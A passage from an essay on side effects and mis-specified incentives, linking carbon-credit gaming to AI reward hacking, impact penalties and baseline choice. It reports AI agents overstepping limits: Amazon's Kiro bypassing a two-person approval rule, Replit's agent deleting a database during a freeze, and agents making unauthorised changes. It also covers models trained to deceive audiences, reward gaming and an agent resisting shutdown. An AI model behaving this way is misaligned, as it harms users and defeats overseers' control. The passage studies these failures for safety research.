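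Factories also destroyed some HFC-23 above their caps, for which they received no credits. These uncredited reductions may have been nearly as large as the excess credits, in which case the CDM's HFC-23 projects had little net effect on global emissions. The scheme would then have been a very expensive way to destroy HFC-23, but not the environmental disaster that critics described.

### What happened at the Russian plants

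The evidence from Russia is stronger, because the rules there changed abruptly. Three Joint Implementation projects covered two chemical sites, KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region and HaloPolymer in Perm. Each site made both HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas for electrical equipment that warms the climate even more than HFC-23, so Schneider and Anja Kollmuss had four production plants to study. They compared the waste figures in the projects' plans and monitoring reports with the plants' historical levels.

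Two of the projects began with the CDM's caps but dropped them in June 2011, applying the change retroactively from January 2010. Kollmuss and Schneider's joint report with Zhezherin found that waste at both projects rose suddenly from the second quarter of 2011, reaching levels unprecedented at those plants. The third project, for SF6 at Perm, never had caps, and its reported waste was also far above historical levels. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 at Perm rose from 2% of the useful SF6 before crediting to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010.

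Higher demand for the products would have raised output and waste by similar proportions, but most of the increase in waste came from a higher rate of waste per tonne. This and the timing make an innocent explanation hard to believe. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all the credits they earned while no caps applied.

The plants may not have physically made all this gas. Kollmuss and colleagues point out that some monitoring reports showed more HFC-23 going into the incinerator than the plant had generated. The SF6 projects claimed to prevent between 93 and 199 tonnes of emissions a year, although Russia's national inventory showed no more than 53 tonnes in any year from 2000 to 2007. The climate would suffer whether or not the plants made the gas, because the buyers of the credits could emit more carbon dioxide in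 exchange for reductions that were not real.

Other parts of the system should have caught this. Independent auditors had to approve the projects' documents. The original plans for two of the projects said the sites had destroyed some of their HFC-23 before the projects began, and one auditor confirmed this. The revised plans said the sites had destroyed none, and a second auditor confirmed that. Scientific American reports Schneider's estimate that only 3% of all Joint Implementation credits came from projects with international oversight.

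As a further protection, the treaty required the host country to cancel one of its own national emission allowances for each credit it issued, so a country that issued worthless credits would have to cut its emissions somewhere else. But the targets for Russia and Ukraine did not account for the collapse of their heavy industry after communism, so both countries had far more allowances than they needed and could cancel some without cutting emissions. Kollmuss and colleagues found that about 95% of Joint Implementation credits came from countries with a large surplus, and that the scheme as a whole may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

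### Changing the baseline

Callon had given a much smaller example of the same behaviour in his *Introduction*. When companies judged managers by earnings per share, the managers improved the reported figure by putting off maintenance. He concluded that measuring tools help to shape what they measure. The HFC-23 baseline was especially easy to shape because the people who gained from a high figure also ran the equipment that produced it.

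Coase's argument has a similar weakness. Crediting in effect gives the factory the right to pollute and lets others pay it to stop. In the river example, the outcome was the same whoever held the right, but that assumed a fixed set of plans. If the fishermen will pay the plant to pollute less, the plant can gain by first polluting more.

In 2010, the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2010) filed a formal request to revise the HFC-23 rules, challenging the waste rate they used. The CDM's Executive Board suspended the rules that year. According to CDM Watch (2011), the same group under its earlier name, the methodology panel then proposed lowering the cap on the waste rate from 3% to 1% or 1.4%.

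With the baseline at 1%, a tonne of refrigerant earns 117 credits instead of 351, and these are still worth far more than it costs to destroy the waste. The main benefit is that 1% lies below the normal range of 1.5% to 4%, so the operator can no longer move the baseline. A factory in that range receives the same credits whether its waste rate is 2% or 3%, which gives it a reason to choose 2%. The operator still has a reason to produce more refrigerant than customers want, at least up to the cap on output.

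In its *Request to the Meth Panel related to the draft revised methodology AM0001*, the Board also considered an alternative rate of 1.2% for factories that burned the HFC-23 from production lines outside the scheme as well as their own. In *The Latest on HFC-23*, Carbon Market Watch calculated that this would earn a project 20% more credits, and called the idea innovative but not strict enough.

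The European Union, whose companies were major buyers, banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market. Climate Control News' *China threatens to vent* reports that Xie Fei, an official at the fund that managed China's revenue from the scheme, responded by warning that factories would stop destroying the gas without the trade in credits. The trade press took this as a ransom demand, but it was also a fair description of the trade, in which buyers had been paying factories to destroy the gas.

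*The political economy of carbon trading*, an essay in the London Review of Books, mentions two further overflows. HCFC-22 itself damages the ozone layer and warms the climate, so paying its makers could delay its replacement. Burning HFC-23 badly also produces dioxins.

Callon wrote *Civilizing markets* while the scheme was still growing, and described carbon markets as collective experiments. He argued that nobody can know in advance how such a market will behave, so its designers have to build in ways to monitor and correct it. Emission permits came out of decades of economic theory, starting with Coase and the Canadian economist John Dales, while the CDM's credits came from a political compromise between the United States and developing countries.

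The HFC-23 affair fits this description fairly well, since people found a fault and changed the rules. But an experiment is only useful if others learn from it, and Callon had complained that market designers rarely carry lessons from one setting to another. The two Russian projects dropped their caps in June 2011, when the CDM's problems with the same gas were already in the news. Governments did eventually draw one general lesson. Their 2021 rules for the Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism still allowed baselines that start from a project's past emissions, but only with a downward adjustment.

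### Why sulphur trading held

Some reframings have worked much better. In 1990, the United States Congress passed a law to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations, the main cause of acid rain, by ten million tons a year from its 1980 level, a cut of about half. Each station received allowances, had to hold one for every ton it emitted, and could buy or sell the difference. Trading began in 1995. The London Review of Books essay reports that the country achieved the cut for about $1 billion a year, compared with the $10 billion industry lobbyists had predicted.

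This scheme had a big advantage over crediting, because nobody had to work out what a power station would have emitted without the scheme. Automatic instruments on each smokestack measured the station's actual emissions. A station that produced extra sulphur dioxide used up allowances and lost money, whereas a Russian chemical plant that produced extra HFC-23 gained credits.

The government gave most allowances away free, roughly in proportion to the fuel each station had burned between 1985 and 1987. Those years were already over when the law passed, so a station could not burn more coal to increase its share. The essay warns that companies have a reason to pollute more if they expect such a handout.

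They can also lobby. Senators and representatives won so many special provisions for their states, including one for North Dakota's brown coal, that the total allowances exceeded the target by about 10%. But the law's drafters had included a correction, which became known as "the ratchet", that cut everyone's allowances by the same proportion until the total met the target. As a result, lobbying could affect who received the allowances but had little effect on how many there were.

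The law also avoided the most contentious part of Callon's dioxin example. Congress chose a quantity instead of a price, so nobody had to agree on the cost of the damage a ton of sulphur dioxide does to lungs and lakes. The figure of ten million tons was roughly consistent with the science and easy to remember. Economists would normally want a cost-benefit analysis first, but the essay considers it fortunate that nobody tried one, because such analyses tend to get stuck in arguments over estimates. Congress still had to answer the moral question, which it did by voting.

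The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, shows how much the ratchet mattered. Its metering and trading went fairly smoothly, but most governments gave their industries slightly too many allowances, and the scheme had no mechanism to take the excess back. The price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide reached €31 in the spring of 2006, then collapsed when companies learned that there were more allowances than emissions, and was about €1 a year later.

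Crediting can succeed too. Kollmuss and colleagues examined the six largest types of Joint Implementation project and judged one, cutting nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants, to be of high quality overall. Strict national targets would also have helped, because a government with no surplus allowances has to make up for every false credit it approves and so has a good reason to check them.

Even the sulphur scheme had overflows. Many power stations switched to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which meant more mining there and long train journeys across the country. Others installed scrubbers, which take sulphur out of the smoke and turn it into solid waste that the station then has to sell or bury. This resembles the landfill option, but here the new harms were apparently small compared with the acid rain the scheme prevented.

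## What counts as a side effect of an AI system

Callon's term "overflow" could cover both the scrubbers' solid waste and the excess gas that earned the Russian plants credits, but AI researchers would describe them as different failures. An AI system that behaved like a scrubber would have a side effect, because it would do its job but also change something else. One that behaved like the chemical plants would be *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the designer wanted the score to measure.

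### The task part and the environment part

To define a side effect exactly, it helps to write out the split that Lindner and colleagues make between a system's task and its treatment of everything else:

true reward = task part + environment part

Nobody writes down the true reward in full. The reward function is the designer's attempt to do so, and it can be wrong in either part.

In the hypothetical chemical plant, the task part is 1 point per tonne and the environment part is −2 points per unit of waste. The fast plan scores 10 on the task and −10 on the environment. The designer got the task part right but in effect set the environment part to 0 for every plan. The reward function therefore overrates the fast plan by 10 points and the careful plan by 2.

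A *side effect* is a change that an AI system causes, that its task did not require, and that its reward function did not score properly. Each condition needs some interpretation.

To say that the system caused a change, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and researchers disagree about which comparison to make.

A task requires a change if making the change is part of doing the task. Moving a box requires the box to end up somewhere else. Making chemicals does not require dirty water in this sense, even if every known process produces some. If "required" also covered changes that are hard to avoid, pollution would not count as a side effect whenever the operator's process made it hard to avoid.

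A reward function can include a change but weight it wrongly. If the plant's designer subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each unit of waste, the fast plan scores 7.5 and the careful plan 5.5, so the agent still picks the fast plan. The waste remains a side effect because the reward function counts only a quarter of the harm.

### The frame problem

The environment part is hard to write because it has to cover everything that should stay as it is. Lindner and colleagues, following Rohin Shah and his co-authors, connect this difficulty to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

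The problem arose when researchers tried to describe a changing world in formal logic. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, gives the example of a lamp. A programmer writes one rule for how pressing the switch changes the light, and another for how selling the lamp changes who owns it. People know that pressing the switch does not change the owner, but a program that reasons only by deduction cannot conclude this unless someone adds a rule for it. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the programmer might need close to 100,000 such rules, nearly all of them stating that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged.

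Logicians eventually replaced the long list with a default, under which a fact stays true unless the program has reason to think that something changed it. The details took a lot of work, especially for simultaneous actions and indirect effects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* considers the technical version "more-or-less solved". (Philosophers still discuss a broader version.)

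This solution does not prevent side effects, because it concerns what *will* stay the same, while the environment part concerns what *should* stay the same. A robot that predicts perfectly which things its route will disturb still has no reason to go around the vase if its reward doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks.

Designers can try a similar default for values, assuming that nothing should change unless the task requires it. An impact penalty makes roughly this assumption. But the default is less reliable for values than for facts. Pressing a switch does leave nearly everything else unchanged, whereas people would welcome many changes they never requested, such as a cleaner river.

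The shared word "frame" seems to be a coincidence, since Callon took it from Goffman's sociology. Callon's frame lets people calculate by leaving out most of the world, whereas the logicians had difficulty because their programs had to account for everything.

### Hacked rewards, learning accidents and externalities

Reward hacking comes from an error in the task part. Suppose the designer rewards the robot whenever a sensor detects a box at the destination. The robot could put some other object in front of the sensor and never move the box. The vase would survive but the job wouldn't be done, whereas in the original example the robot delivers the box and breaks the vase.

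Lindner and colleagues use "side effect" loosely enough to include agents that exploit video games to get high scores. It seems more useful to keep side effects separate from such exploits, because the two failures need different repairs. A better environment part would save the vase but would not get the box moved. One incentive can produce both failures, as the HFC-23 credits may have done by rewarding extra waste and prolonging the use of the refrigerant.

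Some harm happens only because the system is still learning. Suppose the plant's designer has set the right river charge. An untrained agent may still try the fast plan ten times before it learns that the careful plan earns a higher reward. Those ten tries put 50 units of waste in the river and cost the fishermen 100. The reward function scored every unit correctly, so the harm comes from the learning process. Researchers study such accidents under the name *safe exploration*.

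Lindner and colleagues separate these accidents from side effects with a thought experiment in which an oracle gives the agent the best possible policy for its reward function. With that policy, the plant's agent would choose the careful plan from the first day. The robot whose reward ignores the vase would still break it, so breaking the vase counts as a side effect.

Whether a side effect is also an externality depends on who bears it. If the broken vase belongs to the person who gave the robot its task, no outsider loses anything. Nokhiz and colleagues distinguish internal stakeholders, who usually set the objectives and constraints, from external stakeholders, whom the optimisation affects indirectly. They add that a company's own staff can also bear externalities if the company leaves their interests out of the objective, as in the water cooler example.

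### Harms that someone wanted or foresaw

The definition gives less obvious answers when somebody wanted the harm, knew about it in advance, or would be pleased with the result.

| Case | Side effect? | Externality? |
|---|---|---|
| A café owner tells an agent to post false reviews of a rival café, and it does | No | Yes |
| The plant's designer knows and cares about the waste, but leaves it out of the reward | Yes | Yes |
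| The plant's designer knows about the waste and does not care | No | Yes |
| The plant's agent finds a free way to absorb carbon dioxide | Yes, a good one | Yes, a positive one |

The false reviews are the task itself, not a side effect. The rival loses customers, as the café owner wanted. A reward function that perfectly captured the owner's aims would produce the same reviews.

An effect can count as a side effect whether or not the designer foresaw it. Lindner and colleagues describe side effects as the result of considerations that nobody anticipated, which seems too narrow. Nokhiz and colleagues list ignorance, error and a preference for short-term goals as common causes of unintended consequences. A designer with a deadline may know about the river and leave it out because installing a meter would take a month. The agent then behaves as it would if the designer had never heard of the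 river, and the oracle would not help.

The reward function undervalues absorbing carbon dioxide, giving it 0 points. Lindner and colleagues think an agent that could absorb carbon dioxide without sacrificing anything else should do so. But the agent has no incentive to, and a penalty on every kind of change would give it a reason not to.

The most awkward case is a designer who does not care about the waste. The definition compares the reward function with what the designer wants, so the harm to the fishermen no longer counts as a side effect, even though they lose just as much as before. Anyone who thinks the fishermen matter regardless of what the designer wants needs another standard.

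### Obedient to whom?

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) provides such a standard by distinguishing two kinds of alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever this does to other people. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

They illustrate the difference with a developer called Mark, whose recommendation system keeps people engaged on a social network but also increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social. The software and the polarisation are the same in both cases, but in the terms used above, the polarisation is a side effect only if Mark is dismayed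 by it.

Making an AI system follow instructions more faithfully cannot remove an externality that its operator is willing to cause. Suppose the plant's agent obeys its owner perfectly, and the owner gives the fishermen's losses a weight *w* between 0 and 1. To this owner, the fast plan is worth 10 − 10*w* and the careful plan is worth 6 − 2*w*, so the agent picks the careful plan only if *w* is above 0.5. An owner who cares 40% as much about the fishermen's money as about the plant's still gets the fast plan, and the fishermen still lose 10.

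At a weight of 1, the owner is a perfect altruist, so direct and social alignment coincide. Korinek and Balwit warn against relying on this, because an altruist who is wrong about what society wants effectively becomes a dictator if no democratic process can correct the mistake.

Social alignment has its own problem because society may not have a complete set of preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, under some reasonable conditions, no general method can turn individual rankings into a consistent social ranking unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore call a system socially aligned if it respects the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees, even if these leave many choices open.

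The plant example shows how this might work. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's gains and losses, ranks the careful plan (4) above the fast and idle plans (both 0). Someone who gives priority to the worst-off, and thinks the fishermen are the worst-off, ranks the idle plan first, the careful plan second and the fast plan last. They disagree about whether the plant should run at all, but both prefer the careful plan to the fast one, so an agent that picks the fast plan violates a ranking shared by two very different moral views. The owner may object to that ranking, which is presumably why Korinek and Balwit require only near-universal agreement.

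They would accept some externalities. A system that creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs may be worth having, if someone has weighed the losses. But this means social alignment faces all the difficulties of measuring and pricing harm.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a language model to please an audience makes it less honest. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

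The training worked. On social media, the trained Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model. The share of its posts that GPT-4o judged to contain disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. One post about a bombing gave a death toll of 80 when the article said at least 78. In sales, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

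Across the two models and five kinds of harm, the rate rose in nine out of ten cases. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same method that raised Qwen's. The abstract reports the increases as percentages of a small base, which makes them look larger. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is about three extra pitches in a thousand. Its election figures also combine results from both models. The 4.9-point gain in votes is Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in election disinformation is Qwen's, and Qwen gained only 2.4 points. Llama's election disinformation also rose, by 26%, so the direction of the result is the same.

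Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the model had learned something that works on humans and not only on simulated customers. The comparisons don't show whether people preferred those pitches because of the false claims.

Whether the false claims count as a side effect depends on what the seller wants. Training rewarded the model for being chosen, not for accuracy, although the prompts told it to be truthful. If the seller wants honest pitches, the misrepresentation is a side effect, because the pitch sells but also leaves customers with a false belief, which the reward did not measure. If the seller only wants sales, the model has direct alignment and the failure is social. El and Zou are describing the social failure. They write that these harms usually fall on the public, and that the organisations responsible may answer for them only when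 a court finds them liable.

Populist rhetoric is harder to classify. The share of Qwen's campaign statements that contained it rose from 26.7% to about 30%, including an attack on "the radical progressive left". Voters would be divided over whether such rhetoric is harmful or just campaigning, so it is probably one of the choices that social preferences leave open.

### Side effects of language-model agents

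An agent that can only read files has few ways to damage them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents and estimated their use from download figures. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

These agents follow instructions instead of maximising a reward function written for the task. The instruction works like the task part, and most of the environment part goes unstated. Someone who asks an agent to reply to a customer's email does not add that it should leave the rest of the inbox alone.

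In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the test of office tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 9.4% of runs when the object of the request stood more or less alone, 22.1% when it belonged to a series or a thread, and 21.0% when related records sat in another tool. For instance, an agent that had to answer a customer about an outage might also comment on the internal ticket for the same outage. This pattern fits well with Callon's claim that things carry their connections with them, although the researchers did not design the test to isolate the effect of connections.

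Not all of these changes are strictly side effects. An agent that guesses what an ambiguous request means has made an error in the task itself, so the 4.1% rate on unambiguous requests is the better estimate of side effects. In a separate trial with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the definition directly. It uses one automatic check for whether the agent did the task and another for a specific harm that nobody requested. In one example, a user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script twice must not add the same lines again. The agent merges the files correctly, but it prevents the duplication by emptying the source file.

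Four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks. They completed the task but caused the harm in 58.2% of cases, and avoided the harm while completing the task in 37.0%. These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues had a model reword ordinary programming tasks until some other agent did damage, and kept only the rewordings that led to damage. Human reviewers also judged about one in six of a sample of the final tasks to be flawed.

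Nobody can compute the best possible policy for a language model, so the oracle test is unavailable, but we can still compare models to see whether more capable agents avoid the harm. The four models were all stronger than the ones used to find the tasks, and they still caused the harm more often than not. This suggests that much of the harm comes from what the instructions leave out, not from limited ability. Newer models did improve somewhat. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task harmfully in 72.0% of cases and Opus 5 in 56.2%.

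### Acting when the task itself is wrong

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, measured a failure that is easy to confuse with side effects. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks for agents in simulated environments. The agent should do the task in one version of each pair. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, that makes it wrong to proceed, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. A pair counts only if the agent handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

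The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined. In one case, seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

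Most of these failures are not side effects. Half the pairs ask only for information, so the worst outcome is a wrong or unjustified answer. In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have declined, they took no harmful action but failed to say that they were declining. When an agent did cancel the flight, it was following an instruction to do so, and its mistake was to start a task it should have questioned.

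Two of the results bear on side effects. Models declined about as often when the task would change something (63.0%) as when it only asked for information (62.0%), so the prospect of changing something did not seem to make them more careful. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it. In those cases, as in the example of the perfect sensor in the river, the agent had the information but it did not change the agent's choice.

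Incidents outside the laboratory are just as mixed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 cases from two public databases and found 261 in which the system went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. The databases contain only reported cases, so the numbers do not measure how common such failures are. The category is also broad enough to include an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin when she wanted a more professional photograph, which is mainly a case of doing the task badly.

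OpenAI's Operator caused a clearer side effect when a journalist asked it to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He bore the cost himself, so it was not much of an externality. Amazon's Kiro agent caused both a side effect and an externality. Asked to fix a bug, it bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent. Replit's coding agent, which deleted a company's database, is a different case because the company's founder had explicitly ordered a freeze on changes, so the agent disobeyed an instruction that covered the harm.

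In these cases it is easy to attribute the change to the agent, because eggs are not bought, and databases are rarely deleted, unless someone or something acts. It is much harder to say which changes an AI system caused in a river or a country's politics, because both would keep changing without it.

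## Choosing the baseline for an AI's impact

To say what a chemical plant did to a river, we must estimate what the river would have been like without the plant. To calculate an impact penalty, we need a similar estimate for everything an AI agent might change. Researchers use the term *baseline* for the state or course of events against which they measure the agent's impact.

### The penalty formula

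Most proposals fit a formula that Lindner and colleagues set out:

reward = specified reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

The specified reward is whatever the designer wrote down, such as 1 point per tonne of product. The deviation is a number that grows as the actual state of the world moves away from the baseline. The scale λ (lambda) is zero or more and sets how many points the agent loses for a given deviation. The agent ignores its impact when λ is zero and usually does nothing when λ is high enough.

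Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) made an early proposal of this kind in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted a powerful AI to pursue a simple goal, such as making paperclips, without transforming the world. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. To make this a real possibility that the AI can reason about, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares its predictions for a world where the signal arrived and one where it didn't.

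Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities because small actions can have large effects that nobody could foresee. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and goes on to swing a very close election. They don't want to count this as a high impact, since many other trivial events could have done the same.

Later researchers mostly replaced "never switched on" with a *no-op*, an action that does nothing. A no-op is easier to simulate, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it is not quite the same, because an AI can affect its surroundings just by being present.

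### Three baselines

The simplest choice is the *starting-state baseline*, the world as it was when the agent began, which the designer only has to record. But the agent is then also penalized for changes it didn't cause. Suppose an earlier owner of the invented plant left 3 units of waste in the river, and the current carries away 1 unit a day. After three days the river is clean, which puts it 3 units away from its starting state. The agent could avoid the penalty by discharging 1 unit a day to keep the river dirty. Researchers call this behaviour *interference*.

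The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. Someone, possibly the agent itself, has to predict the whole course of events without the agent. At the plant, the river in this prediction is clean by the third day, so the agent has no reason to top up the waste.

An inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of a vase that will fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each step the vase stays intact, and 15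 steps remain. An agent that leaves the vase safe scores 50 − 15 = 35 points. One that collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt keeps nearly all 50. This is called *offsetting*, because the agent undoes its own earlier effects.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing for one step. The agent loses 1 point when it rescues the vase. From then on, the rescued vase is part of the baseline. If the agent leaves it alone, it ends up with 49 points, and putting it back would lose it another point.

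Comparing states after a single step misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it hits the ground, the comparison doesn't count the damage, because the falling vase would break even if the agent did nothing in that step. Researchers therefore add *inaction rollouts*. They predict what would follow if the agent did nothing more, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and compare the two futures. This requires a world model that can predict several steps ahead.

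Turner and colleagues explain what a designer would have to believe to choose each baseline. The starting state makes sense if people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. Inaction from the start makes sense if processes already under way will bring the world to a good state. Stepwise inaction makes sense if people keep adjusting to what the agent does. Each belief is plausible in some settings, but none holds for a river that an earlier owner polluted and that will never recover on its own.

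### Sushi and vases

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in *gridworlds*, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. Besides the vase room, they built a sushi restaurant where a belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. The researchers combined each baseline with several deviation measures and averaged the results over 20 runs, scoring the desired behaviour as 1 and the unsafe behaviour as 0.

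| Baseline | Sushi for a customer | Vase about to fall |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Usually leaves the dish alone (0.8) | Almost always leaves the vase safe (0.98) |
| Starting state | Takes the dish away, with most measures | Leaves the vase safe |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves the dish alone | Puts the vase back, with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Leaves the vase safe |

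The exceptions are less encouraging than they look. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the sushi alone under one measure, but only because the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did and so had no influence on its choice. With the inaction baseline, the vase stayed safe under some measures because they did not penalize reversible actions, so the agent had nothing to offset.

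The agent with no penalty did well in both rooms, so the penalties themselves caused most of the bad behaviour. This is a small but clear example of Callon's claim that trying to bring one overflow into the calculation can produce another. Penalties were still useful in a third room, where the agent could reach its goal sooner by pushing a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. The agent with no penalty did this, but two of the three main measures prevented it, whichever baseline was used.

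The failures are stronger evidence than the successes. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. For each penalty, they also chose the λ that scored highest on the designer's true preferences, which the agents could not see. A penalty that failed under these conditions has a flawed design, but one that succeeded might still fail with a worse model or a badly chosen λ.

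Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in a different set of rooms. The starting-state version of their agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person, the inaction version put the vase back, and the stepwise version did neither.

### The open front door

These results made the stepwise baseline look like the best choice, and some researchers still use it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction. But by 2020 Krakovna had come to think the stepwise baseline gave up too much.

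*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to a shop. It opens the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 10 points. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives this penalty when it opens the door, because the predicted future contains a broken vase, and closing the door afterwards doesn't remove the penalty. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty, while going back to close it takes time. The inaction baseline is still a house where nobody opened the door, so the agent has a reason to close it.

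Krakovna's blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming example. An agent driving along a straight road has to accelerate to get moving. Once it has, doing nothing means the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and then has no reason to brake. It would probably receive another penalty for stopping, because stopping would then deviate from doing nothing.

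Offsetting is therefore sometimes what people want. Putting the vase back on the belt defeats the purpose of the task, whereas closing the door only reverses a step taken to complete it. The stepwise baseline discourages both actions, and the inaction baseline encourages both.

Krakovna proposes returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the result of the task lasts. If the agent earned 2 points for every step with an intact vase, instead of 50 points once, the reward would outweigh the penalty of 1 per step and the agent would leave the vase alone. The 2020 paper's experiments support part of this proposal. An agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible took the customer's sushi in every episode without a baseline, and in none with an inaction baseline. When the agent used a neural network to approximate the calculation, the rates were 0.64 per episode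 without the baseline and 0.05 with it. But none of the paper's test rooms had the vase on the belt, so the experiments don't show whether the reward can prevent harmful offsetting.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to protect the result may also lead the agent to ignore harm that comes with that result. Many tasks, such as running a chemical plant, have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps earning points after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of reaching the goal, which the agent should leave alone, from other effects, which it may undo. This requires a distinct goal and a reliable causal model, and they leave the general case open.

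Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that whether an agent should undo an action also depends on how long ago it acted. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it on the way out. Reversing something it did years ago is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on the change. They consider a compromise in which the agent plans over a fixed period and compares its plan with doing nothing for that period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door but not to demolish a bridge it built years ago. The compromise still allows harmful offsetting within the period and misses any damage that appears afterwards.

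### Doing nothing on a motorway

Inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing probably means a crash, so a stepwise baseline compares each action with a crash. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, which isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Inaction from the start has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

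Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it should describe what happens by default. Those outcomes may be bad, but they are not the agent's side effects because the agent does not cause them. Lindner and colleagues say the baseline should be a safe policy. Krakovna's view fits the sushi restaurant, where the customer would have eaten the dish with or without the agent. It fits a driver much less well, because if the agent is the only one steering and it stops steering, most people would say it caused the crash.

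Armstrong and Levinstein's original version works better in the motorway example than the no-op does, because if nobody had switched the AI on, a human would have gone on driving. But this helps only where a human would have done the job safely, and some cars may have no human driver. The alternative is to write a safe default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues mention this possibility but think such a default is hard to define without reference to the particular task.

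One proposal from insurance defines a default for each action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging AI agents a toll before each action that affects the outside world. The toll is the risk of the action minus the risk of a safe default, which is the least committing action that serves the same intent. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is to draft the payment for someone to approve. The equivalent for a car might be to slow down and pull over. This avoids using a wreck as the baseline, but somebody has to write a default for every kind of action.

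### Carbon credits and moving baselines

Carbon crediting uses a similar formula:

payment = price × (baseline emissions − actual emissions)

The payment, like most impact penalties, depends on a course of events that never happened. The HFC-23 operators could influence their own baselines, which raises the questions of who sets an AI's baseline and whether the agent can shift it.

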